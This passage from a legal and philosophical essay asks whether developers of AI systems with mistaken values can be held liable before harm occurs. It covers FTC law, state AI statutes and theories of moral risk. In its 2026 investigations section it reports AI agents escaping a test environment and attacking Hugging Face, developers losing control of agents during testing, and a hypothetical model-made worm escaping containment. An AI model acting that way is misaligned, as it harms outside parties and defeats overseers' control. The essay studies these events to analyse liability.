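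These readings lead to different results in the home-care case. If "likely" refers to each client and means more likely than not, a 1 per cent risk is far too small. If the FTC can multiply probability by severity, as the commissioners did, an expected loss of $2,000 per client might be enough. On a third reading, between these two, it is enough that the practice will probably injure some consumers. A flaw that will almost certainly injure about 100 people would then satisfy even the administrative judge's definition. The statute's plural "consumers" gives this reading some support.

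The federal appeals court in Atlanta never settled the question. When it suspended the FTC's order in late 2016, it doubted that "likely" could cover something with a low likelihood. In its final decision in 2018, it assumed for the sake of argument that careless data security could be an unfair practice, and it traced the standard to the common law of negligence. It struck down the order instead because the FTC had told LabMD to run a "reasonable" security programme without saying what the programme had to include. A company that breaks such an order can face heavy penalties, and the court thought that no judge could enforce such a vague order without managing the company itself.

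An order to give an AI system reasonable values would have the same defect. The FTC could avoid it by requiring the system to send a carer whenever the chance of a fall is above one in twenty, because anyone could check the records. But the FTC would then have to decide that one in twenty was the right threshold, and the statute doesn't specify how to weigh safety against an undisturbed morning.

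### The 2026 investigations

ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official confirmed a broad FTC investigation into unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. About two weeks later, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

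The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. A main question is whether the companies took reasonable precautions to protect users from unpredictable behaviour, such as unauthorised actions during testing. The agency has used the same approach against companies that failed to protect customers' data, as in LabMD. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks should be liable for any resulting harm. The unfairness test would let the FTC act earlier, before such harm occurs.

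California went further on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July. Experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical, in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer might be liable in negligence to the machines' owners.

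California's claims don't depend on any owner's loss. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials stop conduct that harms or endangers a community. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also argues that people with internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. The home-care client who buys an alarm pendant has the same kind of expense.

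According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. It wants injunctions, any profits from the misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the injunctions and profits matter more. No court has ruled on the claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

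The case suggests that officials can challenge a developer's conduct even before it releases a model. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), issued when his office subpoenaed OpenAI in October, described a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks during testing and development as well as after release. But both states sued only after something had gone badly wrong. Even when officials can act before anyone is injured, someone has to notice the danger first, and officials, like families, often notice it because of an accident.

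### A recall without a crash

Car regulation offers a clearer example of action before harm. In October 2020 Tesla added a "rolling stop" feature to the test version of its driver-assistance software. When the car reached a junction where every road had a stop sign, it could drive through at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping if it detected no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby and met some other conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, met Tesla in January 2022 to discuss the feature. Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and turned the feature off with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths linked to the feature.

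The software did what Tesla designed it to do, and many human drivers do the same thing. The fault lay in how Tesla had weighed a small saving of time against a small risk of a collision, so it was an error in the value specification. The recall shows that a regulator can make a developer change such a choice before anyone gets hurt. The remedy was also cheap, because Tesla could update every car remotely.

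The regulator had two advantages that it would lack in the home-care case. Federal law already let it order recalls for defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. Traffic laws already required human drivers to stop at stop signs, so the agency could apply that rule to a machine without working out how much a few seconds of a driver's time are worth. There is no similar rule about how many unwelcome visits an elderly person should put up with.

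The recall also doesn't show that regulators can correct any trade-off they dislike. If Tesla's software had stopped completely at every sign but then waited a minute to be safe, it would have irritated drivers and might have made the roads more dangerous. The agency would still have had to leave the length of the wait to Tesla and its customers unless it could show a safety defect.

### What AI statutes require

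Legislatures have also started to write rules for AI developers directly, and the table compares five examples. California's SB 1047 never became law, but it came closest to putting the ordinary duty of reasonable care into a statute. The SB 813 row describes the bill as introduced in 2025. The EU AI Act row covers the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale damage.

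| Law | Duty | Standard of fault | Must there be harm? | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Negligence | No, if the breach posed an imminent threat to public safety | State attorney general | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later breaches |
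| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Breach is enough, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | No | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | None, but developers could seek safety certification from private bodies | Certification would give a defence to some injury claims | No | Private bodies that the attorney general selects | Loss of certification |
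| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Breach is enough | No | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 101 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure | Intention or negligence | No | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

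Most of these laws apply only to very large models. SB 1047 was limited to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that EU law presumes a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and that the Commission can also designate other models.

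The home-care developer would probably fall below these thresholds, even if it built its agent on another company's large model. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He said that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a developer used a system in a high-risk setting.

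State laws also face opposition in Washington. According to the Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty different state standards. His own agreement with the leading AI companies is voluntary. When reporters asked whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News.

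### Duties to disclose and duties to be careful

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. A developer covered by SB 53 has to publish its approach to catastrophic risk and follow it, but the developer writes the approach itself. A developer that promised a week of testing and did it could comply, even if a reasonable developer would have tested for six months.

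Under a duty of care, a developer can follow its own published plan exactly and still break the law if the plan is unreasonable. SB 1047 would have imposed such a duty. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would similarly have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The EU's AI Act does impose a duty of this kind. Providers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and Article 101 allows fines for negligent breaches. The Commission has been able to impose those fines only since August 2026.

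An auditor can check that a developer followed its plan or judge whether the plan was good enough. SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit of compliance in addition to reasonable care. SB 813 relied on optional outside certification, which would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. An injured person could therefore have lost a claim because a private body had approved the model, even if that body had missed the flaw.

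Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful about documentation, which they argue makes developers safer and protects responsible ones from liability. They say strict documentation rules for aviation software made oversight possible without stifling innovation. But they also say that before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, the system of governance in Japan encouraged operators to overlook uncomfortable facts while complying with formal procedures. Documentation is better evidence of care when someone outside the company can challenge it.

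Disclosure can also lead to a duty of care indirectly. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute was meant to prevent the sort of harm that occurred. Complying with the statute doesn't usually prove that a company was careful, unless a legislature decides otherwise. So a published framework could help an injured client whether the developer broke its promises or kept promises that were too weak. But it would help her only after the injury. Disclosure alone does not entitle an official to demand a better plan before then.

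### Whether any of these laws reaches wrong values

None of the American statutes in the table makes it unlawful to give a system the wrong values. SB 53 comes nearest, because it counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not cover a model that faithfully applies bad values unless the result is one of the few kinds of disaster it lists.

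The EU's AI Act goes further. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and one of its recitals mentions problems of control over alignment with human intent. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists misalignment with human values among the model features that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example. A regulator could therefore ask a large developer about its model's values before anyone is hurt.

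That still isn't a general power to correct moral mistakes. Under the code, bad values matter because they may lead to large-scale risks, and fundamental rights are the standard for judging them. The EU's Charter recognises the right of elderly people to live in dignity and independence. An official could cite that right against an agent that ignored every refusal. But the right would not help her choose between five unwelcome visits per fall and twenty, because a defender of either rate could say that it respected both dignity and independence.

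The FTC once had a broader power, at least on paper. In the 1960s, its tests of unfairness included whether a practice was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous." In 1980 it said it would no longer treat this as an independent test and would focus on consumer injury. It added that emotional effects would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Congress later provided that public policy could not be the main basis for finding a practice unfair. To object to a home-care agent's values, the FTC would now have to show that those values were likely to injure someone.

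Deception law also lets regulators and prosecutors act before harm. A developer does not have to promise anything about its agent's values, but any promise it makes must not mislead people. Suppose it advertises that the agent respects clients' wishes, while its own tests show the agent overriding refusals at ten times the intended rate. The FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive without proving that any client had been harmed. California's complaint similarly alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safe testing misled the public.

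This route works well for technical errors, because an official can compare what the company said with what the system does. It also works for some errors about preferences, if the company falsely claims to have asked its clients. It does not cover an honest moral mistake, because a developer that truthfully announces a rate of twenty has deceived nobody, even if twenty is far too high. Where disclosure is optional, a developer can also reduce its exposure by saying less about its system's values, which would make those values harder for others to judge.

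### Vagueness, ignorance and lost benefits

A duty to avoid unreasonable risk may be too vague to enforce before harm occurs. People have to know what the law forbids, especially if they can go to prison for it. The LabMD decision shows that courts may apply a similar principle to civil orders. Negligence law is just as vague, but a claim usually concerns one accident and one precaution that might have prevented it. Without an accident, a regulator could object to any of a system's many design choices.

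One reply is to have legislatures or agencies write specific rules, such as a requirement to test how the agent responds to refused visits and to correct it if it overrides refusals at more than twice the intended rate. That rule would have caught a developer whose agent overrode them at ten times the intended rate. But a developer can comply with specific rules and still miss a danger that nobody listed. A legislature could use them alongside a general duty and reserve the heaviest penalties for breaches of the specific rules. Neither kind of rule avoids the moral question, however. The example rule measures the agent against the intended rate, and the developer can choose any rate it likes.

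Regulators may also know too little. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect AI companies to understand their systems much better than officials do, and they warn that rules may fall behind the technology or come to reflect the industry's wishes. Courts consider one case at a time, after the event, so they have more time to learn what happened. A company would also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

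Officials can reduce this disadvantage by demanding information, and the power to do so may be as useful as the power to punish. SB 53 and the RAISE Act should help, since they require companies to report serious incidents whether or not anyone sues. But California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state is right, even a government with subpoena powers can struggle to find out what a developer knows.

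More information would help less with a moral error. A regulator who had every test result for the home-care agent could say exactly how many visits it imposed and how many falls it caught. But she would know no better than the developer or the client how many imposed visits are justified to catch one fall. She might have more authority to decide, because an elected legislature gave her the job. That is a reason to accept her decision, though it could still be wrong.

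The last objection is that acting early can prevent more good than harm. Suppose the home-care agent causes 100 serious injuries a year by missing visits but prevents 300 that human schedulers would have allowed. If a regulator takes it off the market for a year while the developer repairs it, there will be 200 more serious injuries than if it had stayed in use. Florida's request to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails raises this concern on a much larger scale, since nobody knows what those models would do for people. A court that awards compensation for a particular injury doesn't have to predict how much good a system would do.

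If the developer can repair the agent while clients continue to use it, a regulator could order the repair instead of a ban and get most of the benefit without the 200 extra injuries. Tesla's cars stayed on the road throughout the recall. The legal tests also take benefits into account. The FTC has to consider whether they outweigh the injury, and taking a justified risk is not reckless.

This reply depends on officials being able to compare the benefits with the risks. They can when both are injuries, as in the example. If the benefit of fewer visits is privacy, they must first decide how much privacy is worth. A regulator who gets that wrong will impose the mistake on every client, while a developer's mistake affects only its own clients, who may be able to find another company.

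## Whether moral risk is like physical risk

All four views deal more easily with a home-care agent that departs from its specification than with one whose specification is morally wrong. One explanation is that courts and regulators lack evidence about moral errors. Another is that risking a moral mistake is not a fault, in which case a developer could not be careless or reckless merely by taking that risk. Philosophers call the supposed fault moral recklessness, and they disagree about whether it exists.

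### The cake and the steak

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues that moral risk is not like physical risk, though he admits this view is not intuitive. In his first example, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that she is fairly sure contains syrup. She then remembers that she had arsenic in a similar bottle last week. She thinks she threw it out but isn't certain. The bottle does contain syrup, but it would still be seriously wrong for her to use it.

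Martha is choosing between steak and tofu and would prefer the steak. She has studied the biology and philosophy of eating meat and concluded that it is permissible, but she has the doubts anyone might have about a philosophical conclusion. She happens to be right. Agnes, who is twelve weeks pregnant, has similar doubts about her view that abortion is permissible, and she is right too. Each of the three women has an option she knows to be permissible. Carla can leave out the syrup, Martha can order the tofu, and Agnes can continue the pregnancy. If Carla has to take the safe option, it may seem that Martha and Agnes do too.

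Weatherson calls this reasoning the "Might" Argument. In Martha's case it runs as follows:

1. Eating the steak might be morally wrong.
2. Eating the tofu is definitely permissible.
3. (Missing premise)
4. So Martha should not eat the steak.

The missing premise has to connect the mere possibility of wrongdoing to what Martha should do, and Weatherson thinks no premise can do this. Other arguments against meat-eating and abortion might still succeed, so he is not defending either practice. He compares himself to someone who rejects Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists is reason enough to believe. Someone can reject the wager and still believe in God for other reasons.

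Weatherson thinks Carla and Martha are uncertain about different things. Carla knows that poisoning people is wrong but doesn't know whether she would be poisoning anyone. Martha knows that a cow has died for her steak but isn't sure how much that matters. Weatherson is a normative externalist, which means he thinks that what people ought to do depends on the true moral standards and not on their beliefs about them. So in his view, Carla's doubts about what is in the bottle can change what she should do, but Martha's doubts about morality can't.

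### Candidates for the missing premise

Under the simplest candidate, which Weatherson calls ProbWrong, it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when the other option is definitely permissible. He objects that this makes ordinary moral doubt incoherent. Suppose Martha is certain that ProbWrong is true and that eating tofu is permissible, and almost certain that eating steak is permissible too. Under ProbWrong, her slight doubt makes eating the steak wrong. If she knows her own mind, she can work this out, so she should be certain that eating the steak is wrong, which contradicts her being almost certain that it is permissible. To be consistent, she would have to be certain one way or the other, although it is reasonable to be unsure about a hard moral question.

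The same objection defeats any principle on which a chance of committing some fault amounts to committing the same fault. A principle can avoid the objection by using two different faults. Ted Lockhart, for example, defends something like the principle that it is irrational to choose an option that might be wrong when another surely isn't. Martha could then be unsure whether eating the steak was wrong and still be sure that it was irrational. Weatherson doubts that this describes her correctly, and he suspects that the appeal of such principles comes from ProbWrong. He doesn't try to refute them one by one, because his opponents could always propose another.

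Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, proposes a principle about blame and illustrates it with Douglas, who wants to kill a pig for dinner. Despite a reasonable effort to find out, Douglas doesn't know whether pigs have a moral status that makes it wrong to kill them for food. He could eat other things that he would enjoy and knows are permissible, but he kills the pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks Douglas is blameworthy even if pigs turn out to have no such status.

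Under his principle, a person is blameworthy for killing a living organism if she knows that she doesn't know whether it has significant moral status, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to kill it. The principle avoids the problem with ProbWrong, because Douglas can be sure that he would deserve blame for killing the pig even if he is unsure whether killing it is wrong.

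Guerrero supports the principle by imagining that aliens arrive on Earth and see us the way we see pigs. If they weren't sure whether we mattered, we would want them not to kill us and would think they had a moral duty not to. He also argues that several moral theories, including utilitarianism and contractualism, could support the principle.

One objection is that the principle makes too many people blameworthy. A person who is 95 per cent sure that trees have no significant moral status still doesn't know it, so she might be blameworthy for having a tree cut down to make a desk. Guerrero suggests that the principle could apply only to people who are less than, say, 80 per cent confident. Douglas would still be blameworthy under that version, but Martha might not be, because she is almost certain of her view.

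The exception matters most for abortion. Guerrero expects his principle to condemn only a minority of women who have abortions, because most either have no doubt about the fetus's moral status or have weighty reasons, such as their health or the difficulty of raising a child. The philosopher D. Moller's 2011 article *Abortion and Moral Risk* also compares abortion with meat-eating. According to Weatherson, Moller thinks people should take moral risk into account but that other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. Negligence law similarly weighs physical risk against other considerations.

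### Caring about right and wrong as such

Weatherson's main argument is that Martha's case is more like a decision about one's own welfare than like Carla's. In his example, a man called Bob passes an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows that he will not enjoy the art and has nothing more to learn from it. A colleague mistakenly believes that appreciating beauty is part of a good life whether or not one enjoys it, and Bob thinks there is a small chance that the colleague is right. Visiting the gallery would be almost no trouble, but Bob walks straight home.

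Weatherson thinks Bob is perfectly rational. Bob would be irrational to risk the things that actually make his life go well, for example by eating a cake that might contain arsenic. That doesn't mean he must protect everything that might, on some theory, be part of a good life. His only motive for visiting the gallery would be to improve his welfare, whatever welfare turned out to be, and Weatherson finds that motive perverse.

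He says the same about Martha. He assumes she is right about how much the cow's interests count, so her only motive for turning down the steak could be a desire to avoid wrongdoing as such. The philosopher Michael Smith calls that kind of motive a fetish. He argues that good people care about honesty, fairness, and the welfare of their families and friends, and not just about doing whatever is right. Someone who dives into a river to save a child, for example, does it for the child's sake.

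Moller has an example that seems to show the opposite. Frank, the dean of a medical school, has to choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork.

Weatherson agrees that Frank behaves badly but denies that moral risk is the reason. A dean has a duty to consider his committee's advice. If four sensible people foresee a catastrophe, they may know something about the plan's effects that Frank doesn't, in which case he is taking a physical risk. To remove these complications, Weatherson supposes that Frank and the committee agree on all the facts, and that the four object only because plan A breaks a rule of Kant's moral theory. He thinks Frank could then ignore their objection.

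Weatherson admits several awkward consequences of the fetishism charge. When people say they made a great sacrifice because it was the right thing to do, he has to say that they were really moved by a more specific value, such as justice or keeping a promise, even if they couldn't name it. He also accepts that it is reasonable to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or a form of free-riding. He once tried to extend the charge to Guerrero's argument, but he now thinks that argument may concern particular vices like these.

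Someone who favours moral caution could go further and say that Martha might turn down the steak for the cow's sake. She doesn't know how much its death matters, so she gives it some weight in case it matters a lot. Weatherson could reply that she would be protecting the cow from something that isn't wrong. But Carla's concern for her guests doesn't seem perverse, even though there is no arsenic to protect them from.

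The charge is also about motives, which matter less in law than in ethics. Breach depends on conduct, so a developer that reviewed its agent's values only to avoid bad publicity could still have taken reasonable care. Recklessness does depend on a person's state of mind, but the question is whether he was aware of a risk, not why he might have avoided it. So even if Weatherson is right about good people, a legal duty to take moral risk seriously would not require anyone to have the motive he calls a fetish.

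### Whether a false moral view is an excuse

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, also denies that moral doubts affect what people should do, but for a different reason. Her opponents reason like a homeowner who buys fire insurance because even a small chance of a fire justifies the premium. In their view, someone who is 90 per cent sure that an act is a minor duty, and 10 per cent sure that it is a grave wrong, should refrain from it.

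Harman objects that this approach would excuse too many people. If a person's confidence in different moral views determines what she should do, then someone who is certain of a false view should do what that view requires. And people aren't to blame for doing what they should do given their beliefs. Anne isn't to blame when she gives her dying husband poison that she has every reason to think is a cure. Max kills innocent people to protect a Mafia family's financial interests, sincerely convinced that loyalty requires it. If moral beliefs excused people the way factual beliefs do, he would be as blameless as Anne. Harman thinks he is plainly to blame, because he knows that he is killing innocent people.

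Weatherson makes a similar comparison. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, but the food makes the spouse very ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, because he shares the sexist attitudes of his time. When they discover their mistakes, Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed, but Hannah has no reason to reproach herself.

Under Harman's own theory, which she calls Actualism, what a person should do usually depends on her non-moral beliefs and on which moral standards are actually true. Physical risk therefore matters as much as ever. A police officer at a shooting range should not fire if she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. But suppose a father has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he thinks there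 is a 10 per cent chance that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the possible wrong were grave enough, moral caution would require him to break his promise, which would disadvantage Sue. Harman thinks he should teach Sue anyway, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he refused.

In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, Geyer (2018) replies that Harman's argument works against only a few theories, which nobody defends. He thinks theories of moral uncertainty should be about what is rational given a person's moral beliefs, not what is morally right. On this view, Max could act rationally and still deserve blame.

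Geyer also suspects that people blame Max because they assume he has no good grounds for his beliefs. Geyer feels less sure that Max is to blame when he imagines that Max grew up among people who thought such killings were justified, and that every moral authority Max knew agreed. Harman rejects this kind of defence. She says ethics is hard, so people can think carefully, listen to the arguments and still reach terrible conclusions, and she would blame them for acting on those conclusions.

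If Geyer is right, rationality still requires moral caution, so a developer that ignored its own moral doubts would be irrational. But irrationality is neither a tort nor a crime. Someone arguing that the developer was legally at fault would need something closer to Guerrero's claim that ignoring such doubts is blameworthy.

### Stakes, confidence and evidence

Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, argues that moral and factual uncertainty matter in the same way, and that the cases that suggest otherwise differ in other ways. She begins with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug B will probably relieve it. One of A and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which. She should prescribe B, even though she knows it isn't the best drug.

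In Field's moral version, a patient asks another doctor, Tanishka, to amputate a healthy leg because it doesn't feel like his own. If she refuses, he may try to do it himself. She knows she should respect his autonomy and avoid harming him, but she doesn't know which matters more here. Depending on the answer, amputating could be very good or very bad, and so could refusing and keeping him under surveillance. She could also refer him for psychiatric therapy, which is unlikely to cure him but may relieve some of his symptoms, and is neither morally good nor bad. Field thinks Tanishka should choose therapy, for the same reason that Jackson's doctor should prescribe drug B.

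Even if moral risk matters, it seems acceptable for Martha to order the steak. Field points out that people accept small physical risks too. In her example, Amber drives to an art gallery for pleasure, although there is a slight chance that she will kill someone on the way. Most people would allow her to go. Martha risks doing a much smaller wrong, so it is not surprising that they would allow her to eat the steak.

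Field then changes the details of Martha's case:

- Martha may be choosing whether to eat meat and dairy products for the rest of her life, so much more is at stake.
- Louise has studied the question but is much less sure than Martha, and she suspects herself of wishful thinking.
- Nora is as confident as Martha, but she has never looked into the question, although as a philosophy student she easily could.

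All three seem more reckless than the original Martha. These differences in stakes, confidence and evidence would matter in the same way if the uncertainty were about a drug or a bridge. Weatherson might answer that Louise and Nora show faults of character, such as laziness or self-deception, rather than a separate fault of taking moral risks. He makes a similar point about people who eat meat while believing it is wrong, calling them hypocrites. But a developer that behaved like Nora could be criticized under either description.

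Another worry is that moral caution would prevent progress. Rosa Parks acted against the moral views of many people around her, and if their disagreement should have made her less confident, she might seem reckless. Field replies that disagreement should reduce a person's confidence only if those who disagree have equally good evidence and are equally unbiased. The moral authorities of an unjust society may meet neither condition.

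### The three uncertainties in the home-care case

None of these philosophers was writing about AI developers. Applying their arguments to the home-care agent gives different results for technical, preference-related and moral uncertainty.

A developer who is uncertain about a technical matter is in Carla's position. Whether the agent keeps to its intended rate is a factual question about a machine, and the danger is that a client will lie injured on the floor. Weatherson and Harman could condemn the developer for releasing the agent without checking its rate, just as readily as their opponents could.

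Uncertainty about clients' preferences is mostly factual too, since the developer can ask them. Guerrero explains why it should try hard to find out. He compares Jack, who wants to know whether anyone lives in an abandoned house because he is counting the town's residents, with Jill, who is about to demolish it. Jack can knock and shout, but Jill may have to check every room, because a mistake would be so much worse. A developer whose agent decides whether to check on people after a fall is more like Jill. But part of the question is moral. If some clients refuse visits only because they hate being a nuisance, somebody has to decide how much those refusals should count.

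The third kind of uncertainty is moral risk in the strict sense. Suppose everyone approves of a rate of twenty and nobody disputes the facts, but the developer still wonders whether the right rate is five or a hundred. Weatherson and Harman hold that this doubt makes no difference to what the developer should do. If twenty is right, the developer did nothing wrong by releasing the agent while in doubt. Their view is not especially lenient towards developers, though, because if a hundred is right, the developer acted wrongly. Its sincere belief in twenty is no excuse, since it knew that the agent would leave some clients on the floor.

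Both sides could blame a developer that had serious doubts and was wrong, so they disagree mainly about one that had serious doubts, ignored them, and happened to be right. Guerrero would blame Douglas in that position, but Weatherson thinks that no moral risk-taker deserves blame merely for taking the risk. A court that followed Weatherson or Harman would therefore need to know the right rate before it could find fault, whereas a court that followed Field could look at how confident the developer was, what evidence it had, and how much was at stake.

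Guerrero's principle doesn't cover the home-care case, because it concerns killing organisms that may have moral status, and nobody doubts that the clients have it. He lists related principles, including one against doing things that would cause pain to something that may be able to feel it, but he doesn't defend them in detail. None of them is about balancing safety against privacy. Tanishka's conflict between autonomy and harm is much closer to the home-care case.

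Moral objections can also be evidence of physical risk. In an example of Harman's, Betsy can press a button but doesn't know what it does. An adviser whose moral views she rightly trusts says there is a 10 per cent chance that pressing it would be gravely wrong. Betsy should leave it alone, because the warning is evidence that the button may kill or injure someone. Similarly, if an experienced nurse tells the developer that a rate of twenty is immoral, she may know something about how unwelcome visits, or nights on the floor, affect frail people. The developer can't assume that her objection is purely moral without asking for her reasons.

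### Averaging over moral views

A developer that wants to take moral risk seriously also needs a way to measure it. One method is to score each option under every moral view that seems plausible, then average the scores, weighting each by how likely its view is to be true. Harman points out that scores from different views are hard to compare. Suppose someone could stop a train from killing five people by pushing one person in front of it. A utilitarian thinks it is wrong not to push, and a Kantian thinks it is wrong to push. It is very hard to say whether not pushing is as bad on the utilitarian view as pushing is on the Kantian view.

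The home-care developer would face the same difficulty. Suppose it thinks the right number of unwelcome visits to accept for each fall found is equally likely to be five or a hundred. If it counts an unwelcome visit as one unit of harm under both views, finding a fall in time is worth either 5 or 100 units. The average is 52.5, so the agent should accept about fifty-two visits for each fall found. But the developer could equally well count finding a fall as one unit of benefit under both views. An unwelcome visit then does either 0.2 or 0.01 units of harm. The average is 0.105, so the agent should accept only nine or ten visits. The developer's doubts are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes only from the choice of unit.

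Physical risks seldom raise this problem. An engineer who doesn't know whether brakes will fail once in 1,000 journeys or once in 10,000 can measure both possibilities in the same unit, such as the number of injuries.

People who favour moral caution also disagree about which method to use. In an example from Weatherson, a person divides her confidence among three moral theories and has four options. Option A is the right one, but she thinks choosing it would be horrible, so the table scores only the other three. A negative score means that a theory forbids the option.

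| Option | Theory X (50% likely) | Theory Y (10% likely) | Theory Z (40% likely) | Chance that it is permissible | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

Lockhart would choose B, because it is the most likely to be permissible. Andrew Sepielli, another defender of moral caution, would choose D, because it has the best average. (Weatherson gives D an average of −2, but his scores yield −1. The ranking is the same either way.) The person in the example decides to avoid whatever either of them considers worst, and so chooses C, which neither recommends. Weatherson concludes that a theory of moral uncertainty doesn't free people from standards they might doubt, because they can also doubt the theory.

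Moral caution still requires something of a developer, even though these problems make it hard to say exactly what. If every view the developer takes seriously puts the rate between five and a hundred, it has no excuse for choosing one or five hundred. At a rate of one, the agent would override a refusal only if it was certain that the client had fallen. The case for calling a developer morally reckless is therefore strongest when it chooses a rate outside the range it considers plausible. Within that range, a court would find it much harder to say that one choice was more cautious than another.

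### Whether withholding the agent is the safe option

The "Might" Argument works only if one of the options is definitely permissible. Weatherson notes, following Moller, that public policy rarely offers such an option. A legislator who bans abortion or meat-eating may be interfering with people's liberty for no good reason, so she takes a serious moral risk too. Tanishka could refer her patient for therapy, but the home-care developer has no equally safe setting for its agent. A compromise rate of twenty would still be wrong if the right rate were five or a hundred.

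The developer could instead delay or cancel the release. Unlike the legislator, it wouldn't be forcing anybody to do anything, but this still differs from ordering the tofu because its clients would still face the moral question. Care companies would go on using human schedulers, who also have to decide when to override a refusal, and their unwritten rate might be worse than the agent's. As with a regulator's ban, holding back a useful agent could lead to more injuries than releasing it. The developer could say that it isn't responsible for those injuries, but that is another moral claim that might be wrong.

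How safe it is to withhold an agent depends on what people would lose. If the agent only saved care companies some paperwork, releasing it despite serious moral doubts would be like Frank's choice of plan A. If it found people who would otherwise lie injured overnight, the developer could argue under Guerrero's exception that something of substantial moral significance required the release. The developer would still have to explain why it couldn't get most of that benefit with less risk.

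Delay makes most sense when the developer can use the time to learn something. Besides testing the agent and interviewing clients, the developer could ask nurses and critics why they object to the rate, since their reasons may include facts it has missed. But like Douglas, it may make a reasonable effort and still not know the answer. After that, further delay leaves clients with whatever rate their human schedulers happen to use.

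## Whether a system with wrong values has already injured someone

The harm requirement defeats a home-care client's negligence claim only if she has suffered no injury of any kind. Even if she has never fallen, she might argue that the agent has already injured her by managing her mornings according to the wrong values. This argument differs from the claim that risk is itself a harm because it concerns decisions the agent has already made rather than what might happen.

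### Two views of what the client has lost

Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss two views about why people's attitudes to risk matter to them. An attitude to risk is the relative weight a person gives to the possible losses and gains of a risky choice. In one of their examples, Nate and Kate both value dinner at restaurant A more than twice as much as dinner at restaurant B. Both think they have an even chance of getting a table at A and are certain of getting one at B. Nate tries A, while Kate goes to B. They agree about the restaurants and the odds, so only their attitudes to risk explain the difference.

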